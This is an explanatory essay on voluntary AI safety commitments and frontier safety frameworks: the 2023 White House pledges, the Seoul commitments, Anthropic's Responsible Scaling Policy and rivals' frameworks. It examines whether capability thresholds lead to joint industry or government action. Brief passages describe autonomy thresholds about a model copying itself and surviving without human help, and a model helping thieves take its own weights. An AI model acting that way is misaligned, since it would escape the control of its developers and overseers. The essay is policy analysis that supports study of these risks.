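# Whether voluntary commitments by AI developers can lead to joint action across the industry

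## Voluntary AI safety commitments and what counts as multilateral action

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities, to guard them against misuse and theft, and in some cases to hold them back. These promises matter most when made by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Since 2023, the leading frontier developers have signed pledges that governments brokered. Most have also published a frontier safety framework, a developer's own policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Some of the people behind these documents expected that when a model reached a dangerous capability, the developer's response would help persuade rivals and governments to act as well.

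One developer's safeguards may not prevent misuse unless its rivals add them too. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its newest model can guide someone with no training in biology through making a biological weapon. It adds safeguards, which cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. Its rivals sell models that can do about the same but add no safeguards, so anyone who wants the weapon can use one of those models instead.

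*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested its models might double or triple a weapon-maker's chance of success in some relevant areas. Anthropic responded with classifiers, which are smaller programs that check a model's output and block anything related to biological weapons. On some models, they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. Some other companies also run classifiers, but Amodei knew of nothing that obliged any company to keep them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, although everyone would be safer if all kept them. Amodei has an interest in the matter, since Anthropic bears this cost and would gain if its competitors had to bear it too, but the savings from dropping classifiers don't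 depend on his motives.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from any one route to an attack as a product:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with an unguarded model, and half of the attackers favour the careful developer's product. With no safeguards anywhere, three attempts succeed in an average year. That figure falls to two if the careful developer's safeguards work perfectly and its attackers stay with its product, but returns to three if they all switch to a rival. The careful developer's spending on safeguards does prevent some successful attacks while it is ahead and no rival sells the same capability, and some attackers will be too lazy or ignorant to look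 for another product, but such leads don't last. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its own framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, that its measures protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The first of the pledges dates from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) committed the companies to red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a model. The remaining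 promises concerned rewards for finding flaws, labels for AI-generated media, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mentioned particular models, such as the one on red-teaming, covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

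None of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model if testing shows that it is dangerous. A company could comply with the letter of all eight, find in testing that its model helped with biological weapons, publish the finding and release the model anyway.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework. It drew on an idea that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous autonomy, were already developing. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the policy's safety standards. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

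On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories: the seven companies from the first White House round, Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. AGORA's archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes the strongest commitment, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk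 below the threshold.

### If-then commitments

The RSP and the Seoul text both use if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability that triggers the promise. Safeguards are the measures the developer must then take, such as restricting how people use the model or making its weights harder to steal.

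Anthropic arranged its thresholds and safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely after the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It aimed them at catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 it placed its own current models at ASL-2 and began to prepare for ASL-3:

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Early signs of danger, such as weapons information that a search engine would not find but that is too unreliable to use | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines and textbooks create, or low-level autonomy |
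| Security of the weights | Defences against opportunistic thieves | Defences that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat, and that states can beat only at significant expense |
| Safeguards on use | Training the model to refuse harmful requests, a usage policy, public documentation | Automated detection of misuse, deadlines for fixing successful attacks, and no release until expert red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe |

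Anthropic defined the autonomy route into ASL-3 more precisely than the misuse route. A model qualified on autonomy if it succeeded at least half the time on a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. For misuse, which covers the biological case, Anthropic set the threshold only with the word "substantially". It acknowledged that such evaluations were fundamentally difficult and that experts disagreed about the threats.

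Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, more than a hundred security controls, and a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, the cap gives defenders time to notice a theft. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. It applied them as a precaution, because its policy also required them when it could not yet show that a model was far enough below the threshold.

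Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was also largely a unilateral commitment, meaning one that a developer keeps whatever its rivals do. Anthropic measured the danger of its models against search engines and textbooks. It deliberately excluded other companies' models from the comparison so that a reckless competitor could not weaken the standard for everyone. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Later versions widened that exception, and the 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to pause.

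### What makes a promise binding

A promise of this sort can have three quite different kinds of force behind it, and public discussion often runs them together.

A plain voluntary promise is the weakest kind of commitment. The law firm Jones Day called the July 2023 commitments non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The Seoul text is also non-binding and provides for no penalty. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment, anger from its staff and perhaps attention from legislators. It can also change the promise. When Anthropic launched the RSP, it said its board would have to approve any changes, which is a real but internal hurdle. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026.

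A promise can also become enforceable because a company made it in public. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial practices, and it has used that power against companies that broke their published privacy policies. A developer that told customers its classifiers were running after it had switched them off might face a similar case. But this kind of enforcement penalizes the false statement without addressing the danger, so a developer can avoid it by openly withdrawing the promise before breaking it. A pledge about future models is also hard for a regulator to enforce if the developer has reserved the right to revise it.

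A legal duty binds a developer whether or not it has promised anything. The companies that made the White House pledge intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted some such regulations, which require developers to publish their own frameworks. Even where these laws apply, Anthropic's RSP remains voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company meets its statutory obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

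### Three kinds of multilateral action

Anthropic (2026) explained that, in its first policy, it had seen capability thresholds as good moments to move from unilateral to multilateral action, meaning "other AI companies, and/or governments also requiring such safeguards". The "and/or" covers at least three different kinds of multilateral action.

*Parallel adoption* occurs when several developers independently introduce similar safeguards, which each is free to drop. In an *agreement among developers*, each accepts a limit because the others do too, preferably with some way to check compliance. *Government rules* bind developers whether or not they agree. One government can impose rules on the companies within its jurisdiction, but the Seoul signatories had their headquarters in North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China, so covering all of them would require several governments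 to act.

The Seoul commitments, signed by sixteen AI developers, are closer to parallel adoption with a shared deadline than to an agreement among the companies. Each company promised to write its own framework and choose its own thresholds. No clause makes one signatory's duties depend on another's conduct or lets the signatories inspect each other. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the British announcement that he expected the pledge to speed up the creation of shared standards, which suggests that he did not think it had created them. The governments at Seoul also stopped short of setting a shared rule. Twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

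Parallel adoption is the easiest of these to document. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after September 2023. That number is weak evidence of progress towards an agreement or towards law. A developer that writes its own policy will tend to promise safeguards it can manage alone, and those promises are little guide to whether it would accept the more demanding safeguards that need an agreement. Anthropic found ASL-3 feasible at reasonable cost, but it now says that the protections it had in mind for higher levels might prove impossible without collective action. It cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

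Similar documents also set different limits. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm would follow. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP has no cyber threshold. If all three companies had the same model, OpenAI could be obliged to act while the other two were free to carry on.

Why these policies spread is also uncertain. Anthropic credits its own example, which is plausible for OpenAI, whose policy came three months later. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, covered nine additional policies in March 2025, just after the deadline that the Seoul signatories had accepted. The Seoul pledge, which governments brokered, explains that timing at least as well as imitation of a rival does.

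The best argument for a link between parallel adoption and government rules is that legislators borrowed from the frameworks. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union, and Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes. According to Anthropic, these laws mainly adopted the duty to write and publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. That is different from requiring every developer to run classifiers against biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that federal discussions about safety in the United States had "yet to gain meaningful traction".

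## How thresholds were supposed to lead to common action

Anthropic gave its fullest account of how the RSP was supposed to influence others in February 2026, as it replaced the policy. Anthropic called this its "theory of change", a term from charity work for the steps by which an action should produce a larger effect. The theory had four parts:

- **An internal forcing function.** Staff would treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching a model, and so would build them faster.
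- **A race to the top.** Rivals would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws.
- **Consensus about risks.** When a model reached an important threshold, Anthropic would add its own safeguards, then use its test results to urge other companies and governments to act.
- **Looking to the future.** Some later safeguards, such as stopping states from misusing a model, would probably be beyond any one company. Anthropic hoped that the world would see the danger by then and that governments would help.

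Documents from the time support much of this account, even though a company explaining a change of course has reason to describe its old plans favourably. Shortly before the British AI summit of November 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan hoped that similar policies would "be embraced by other competitors", according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, explains that competition might help because a developer that can't train its next model until it has solved a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it.

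### The argument in five premises

Two other texts fill in the reasoning. One is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the group published when it was still called ARC Evals. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and joined Anthropic in 2025, wrote the other, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The authors stress different things and none of them numbers the steps, but together their argument runs roughly as follows:

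1. Other frontier developers adopt similar commitments.
2. When a model crosses a capability threshold, testing yields clear evidence of the danger.
3. That evidence creates agreement about the risk among companies and governments.
4. Agreement leads companies or governments to act together.
5. They act before models need safeguards that no company can provide alone.

If all five premises hold, the whole industry will have adequate safeguards by the time they are needed. The internal forcing function isn't one of the premises because it could succeed even if every other hope failed. Anthropic would then have better safeguards on its own models without other developers having to follow.

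The conclusion requires that agreement leads to action (premise 4) and that the action comes in time (premise 5). Governments often agree that a problem is serious but do nothing about it, and rules are of limited use if they come after the dangerous models have spread. The conclusion depends less on adoption by other developers (premise 1), because a legislature convinced by one company's test results could bind every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that had made no commitments.

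It is less clear whether common action requires clear evidence and agreement (premises 2 and 3). Companies and governments might act together without a threshold to prompt them, for example after a terrible accident, but the commitments would then have contributed little. For thresholds to bring about common action, the test results have to persuade people who weren't already worried.

METR and Karnofsky also had in mind a slower route that didn't require any model to cross a threshold. METR hoped that developers would try out the policies, that outsiders would criticize them, and that regulators could later borrow the procedures and hire the people who had run them. In September 2024, Karnofsky tentatively suggested that more institutions would publish commitments over the next one to two years, that formal standards and outside audits would become more common after that, and that regulation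 might become practicable "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now". Such practice can show legislators how a rule would work, but it does much less to make them want one, so this route also needs some source of political will.

### Why people who disagreed could accept the same promise

METR wanted its proposal to appeal both to people who sought a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. *ARC Evals*, a summary from September 2023, gives an early version of the pitch, in which developers could commit to measurement "rather than arguing over the likelihood of future dangers". Development would continue unless tests found dangerous capabilities, in which case it would stop until protections improved.

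A threshold commitment lets people who disagree about the risk sign the same document without settling who is right. Suppose that testing costs a developer $1 million and that safeguards would cost another $100 million if a model crossed the threshold. A sceptic who puts the chance of that at 1% expects the commitment to cost $2 million. Someone who puts the chance at 80% expects it to cost $81 million and considers the money well spent. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the worried party expects important safeguards soon, while the sceptic expects little beyond some testing.

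Karnofsky had a political reason for wanting such a bargain. In *We're Not Ready*, an October 2023 essay, he wrote that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause, backed by regulation. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon. But he doubted that a large coalition would form around an immediate pause, because some people found the risks far-fetched, some expected to solve the problems along the way, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He thought that all of them should be able to support a pause under stated conditions, and that broader support would make well-enforced regulation easier to get. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and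 OpenAI through her.

The conditional form attracted other supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, were among many who recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science*, according to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*. A paper on "evidence-based" AI policy called for a blueprint that would match possible future conditions, such as specific model capabilities, to policy responses. The newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembled if-then commitments.

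Some people who feared AI did not want the compromise. One reader of Karnofsky's essay replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strictly enforced global pause. If so, advocates were giving ground to industry opinion for no good reason. Another reader, responding to the proposal to turn Hinton and Bengio's idea into a treaty, asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. Karnofsky conceded part of this in 2024. He wrote that testing will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, so people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find the approach cautious enough.

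A more basic weakness is that the bargain postpones the disagreement. Sceptics and worried people both sign because they expect different test results. METR's own case for the idea included the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" If the results are unclear, the two sides can resume their argument, this time over whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

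### The bioweapon threshold as it was meant to work

METR, Karnofsky and Anthropic all used biological weapons as an example. Karnofsky defined the threshold most exactly. He imagined a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model would cross the threshold if its advice gave that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably kept such advice from a determined user, and could keep the model at all only if terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the weights.

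Under the plan, several developers first adopt roughly this threshold and test their models against it (premise 1). They learn from one another's methods, and outsiders compare the developers' policies and point out gaps.

Next, one developer's tests show that a model has reached the threshold (premise 2). In the ideal experiment, novices would try to produce and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment, so Karnofsky suggested substitutes. Volunteers might attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. Researchers could also give novices a human expert to consult, note where the novices needed help, and write quick questions for a model based on those moments.

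Anthropic planned in 2023 to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to set its tests to trigger with a sixfold safety margin, so that it would be warned before a model became dangerous. This is sensible for a company deciding when to prepare its own safeguards, but it makes the evidence less useful for persuading others. A test that triggers early shows that a model is getting close to being dangerous, and a sceptical rival can fairly reply that it isn't there yet. Stronger evidence might not be available until a model is already dangerous.

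The developer then takes its results to other companies and to governments (premise 3). The earlier bargain should make them easier to persuade, because a sceptic who accepted the conditional promise has already agreed that such a result would justify safeguards and only has to accept that the tests were sound.

Rivals with similar models now add their own protections, and governments require the same of any company that refuses (premise 4). An attacker who fails to get help from one model can no longer simply switch to another. Because several developers have already tried the tests and safeguards, officials don't have to invent them in a hurry.

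All this has to happen before models reach the next level of danger (premise 5). Anthropic's tentative sketch of ASL-4 in 2023 included models that could cause millions of deaths if released without safeguards. Their weights would have to be prohibitively expensive for a state to steal, even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. Anthropic expected this to require new security research and "multiple years of advance planning". Any government help would therefore have to start long before such a model existed, perhaps while developers were still dealing with the first bioweapon threshold.

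Even on the proponents' own dates, dangerous models could arrive before regulation, leaving only voluntary safeguards to contain them. According to *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risks, Amodei said in 2023 that AI systems were likely to enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years, which meant 2025 or 2026. Karnofsky's timetable put the earliest regulation based on tested commitments at around the second half of 2026.

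Anthropic's account tends to present one company's safeguards as enough at the first threshold, which would make the gap matter less. They may be enough for the company's own model, but protecting the public already requires common action at that threshold, because attackers can switch to a rival model without safeguards. Under premise 5, that action cannot be delayed.

### The dispute over what was promised

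When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026, Karnofsky and the company's critics disagreed about whether the plan had ever included pausing alone. Karnofsky, who had worked on the rewrite, said a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He said his writing on if-then commitments had always presented policy action as the route to safety and had generally discussed escape clauses, which release a developer from its promise if less careful rivals press ahead. Critics replied that Anthropic had promoted the RSP as a promise to stop. One recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Outsiders have no way to check those conversations, though the early documents are available to read.

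The documents support Karnofsky on the route through policy. METR's 2023 page states that "we expect voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". METR revised that paragraph in October 2023, a month after publication and more than two years before Anthropic's rewrite, because readers worried that it would seem to offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky also wrote in October 2023 that "RSPs alone are not enough". Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* presents the RSP as a possible prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative". A year later, Amodei told a government-hosted summit in San Francisco that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024).

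METR proposed an escape clause with strict conditions in 2023. A developer could keep scaling if it judged the risks from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was "no longer safe". Karnofsky's 2024 paper offered a looser clause, under which a developer might abandon its commitments if someone who wasn't following them came close to building more capable models.

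Both texts suggested wording that developers might use. Anthropic's actual 2023 policy had a much narrower exception. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop, and only in consultation with governments. The exception did not cover an ordinary competitor having a better model.

Anthropic's other statements from this period also read like a promise to act alone. *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the RSP a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and describes the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In the RSP itself, the company committed to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Supporters read it this way too. When a reader complained in 2023 that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, one defender replied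 that they were "very clear" and printed in bold on the second page.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued for releasing such policies early and improving them through use. Readers therefore had fair warning that the tests and safeguards would change, but less warning that Anthropic would remove the pause from the policy, since it had said in 2023 that it expected most updates to be "incremental". Karnofsky is right about the general idea that he and METR put forward, but the critics are right about what Anthropic published. He nearly conceded the critics' point in 2026, when he wished that the original RSP had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments.

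The argument doesn't depend on one developer pausing alone, which isn't among its five premises. But a developer that stops selling or training a model makes a sacrifice, which gives rivals and officials some reason to believe its warning. METR's escape clause would have preserved part of that credibility, because a company could use it only by telling the authorities that its own models had become dangerous.

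## Whether other developers adopt the commitments and keep them

The first premise of the argument is that other frontier developers adopt similar commitments. Most of the large American companies have done so, but few others have. Four of the biggest of these American companies have since weakened the promise that would have restricted them most, which was to stop if their safeguards fell behind.

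### Who published a framework

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a frontier safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR (2025) had listed the same twelve in March 2025, a month after the Seoul deadline, and no other company joined them during the rest of the year. In March 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic, which also makes twelve in total.

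Compliance with the Seoul pledge is easy to check because it requires companies to publish a framework. Twenty companies had signed by December 2025, four more than in May 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, then showed that six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. So ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had done roughly what they promised.

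All twelve companies with frameworks had signed the pledge. But nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver). Since all twenty signatories had made the same promise, something besides the pledge must explain the difference.

### Why the frameworks spread

Anthropic's explanation is the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei thinks the effect is stronger when the careful company is also the leading one, though he admits that being ahead speeds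 up the whole field.

The story is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a rival, or say how often this has happened, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite its safety practices whatever attracted them. Rivals may then misjudge what wins recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Another problem is that a practice adopted to attract staff only has to be visible to them. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has a framework, but finding out whether its thresholds are strict takes much more work.

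Summits, expected regulation and bad press could also have spread the frameworks, and each would produce a somewhat different pattern. If companies were copying Anthropic to win recruits, those that compete with it for the same people would probably publish first. A summit pledge would probably produce a cluster of frameworks around its deadline, including some from companies that rarely lose candidates to Anthropic. Companies preparing for a law would probably publish near its compliance dates and include the parts it requires.

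There is some support for each of these explanations. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for staff and published its framework three months after Anthropic's, well before the Seoul pledge. Naver, based in South Korea, and G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, fit the summit explanation better. Regulation is a good explanation for later revisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades from an American non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The gap between American signatories and the rest does little to show which explanation is right, because American companies probably faced more pressure from recruits, the press and legislators.

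Better evidence would come from internal company records showing why each rival wrote its framework, how many job candidates it had lost before then, and whether customers had asked for a framework in their contracts. None of these records are public. An example of a company copying a practice that no pledge or law called for would also help.

The closest case is embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to using them in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI then did the same. This looks more like imitation than the frameworks do, although thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised. Future cases will be harder to interpret. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors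 by 31 December, and that three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress or in draft. A company that hires an auditor now may simply be preparing for the law.

### How far the frameworks agree

METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. All twelve have measures against misuse of a released model, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. The elements that make an if-then commitment are less common. Nine companies set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all three, and those six companies have all nine elements. Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and deals with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code, rather than the catastrophes for which Anthropic designed its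 policy.

The frameworks are most alike on biological weapons. The table compares three companies' lower thresholds, using wording that Anterola and colleagues collected. The entries on safeguards and decisions draw on Williams and Freund, METR and the Future of Life Institute.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining, and then using, weapons that could be catastrophic | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
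| Required safeguard | At least the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, access controls and security controls | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and security controls during development | Security for the weights, measures against misuse, and conditions for halting release or development |
| Who decides | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance; the board and a separate trust must approve some risk reports | A Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, but leadership can override it | It is unclear which body could halt a release against the wishes of executives |
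| Result | Since May 2025, Anthropic has treated the threshold as crossed, as a precaution | OpenAI has done the same for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the threshold |

All three companies worry about a model that gives substantial help to non-experts. They use similar baselines, since the tools of 2021 included little generative AI, but they don't measure the same thing.

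OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it crosses their thresholds. Suppose that, without AI, a novice has a 1% chance of making a pathogen and then a 10% chance of releasing it effectively. A model raises the first figure to 3% and doesn't change the second. OpenAI's threshold concerns making the pathogen, and the novice's chance of doing that has tripled. Anthropic's also covers using it, so the relevant change is from 0.1% to 0.3%, and someone has to decide whether this counts as significant help. Google DeepMind needs to know how many people would try and how much harm they would do. With ten attempts a year, the model would cause one additional attack every fifty years on average. Whether that is tolerable might depend on whether the attack killed ten people or a million.

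Anthropic conceded part of this problem in April 2026, when it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even its lower threshold. Its higher threshold concerns help with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic said that, if the threshold was read literally, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help of that kind, but it thought this reading missed the risk the policy was about. It expected to revise the wording, and METR's *Published company policies* shows that it has since issued versions 3.3 and 3.4. The higher thresholds also match less well across companies. OpenAI's higher threshold covers a model that could carry out the whole process of making a pathogen without human help, while Google DeepMind has published no equivalent.

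The companies' policies on cyberattacks differ more. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High, the lower of its two danger levels, and so introduced safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements under it.

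Anthropic still limited Mythos to a handful of trusted organizations because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company did more than it had promised, so a framework can be a poor guide to what its developer will do. But restraint without a commitment is less useful for joint action, because rivals can't tell at what point Anthropic would hold a model back again and so have no standard to match.

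Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum that anyone can measure to fix this. A model would need stronger safeguards if repeated trials showed it could complete the whole network attack with a fixed amount of computation. Both April models would have needed them. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any particular number, so there is still no common test in the area where the companies' wording is most alike.

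### Whether companies keep their promises

Most studies of compliance rely on what companies disclose. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and co-authors scored companies' public conduct against the eight White House commitments and found large differences between the companies. Researchers using this method can't distinguish a company that has broken a promise from one that has kept it without disclosing that. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, because publishing the details could help someone steal them.

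The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and uses a broader method. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Published framework |
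|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

The index is meant to improve safety by creating reputational pressure, so it is also a modest test of whether publicity works. Of the eight companies with two grades, one company's grade rose and four companies' grades fell. Those four did not necessarily become less careful. Their models became more capable, and experts may reasonably expect more of a company whose products are more dangerous.

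Publicity may have had more effect on disclosure. Five companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). But NDTV reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the 2026 survey. Mistral said the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify.

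xAI shows how little a published framework can mean. METR found both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment in xAI's document. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding. They gave xAI's framework a D, one step above the grade for two companies that had published nothing.

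The larger problem is that companies have changed their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks had contained all nine of METR's elements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

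Williams and Freund warned in March 2026 that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to lower their own commitments. The later findings are consistent with that, but some companies cited what competitors in general were doing, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's decision caused theirs. If a leader's example is as powerful as Amodei believes, it should be able to weaken other companies' commitments as well as strengthen them.

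This kind of retreat barely shows up in a study of compliance, because a company that has deleted a promise can still get full marks for keeping the rest. Compliance grades are therefore meaningful only alongside a record of what each company used to promise.

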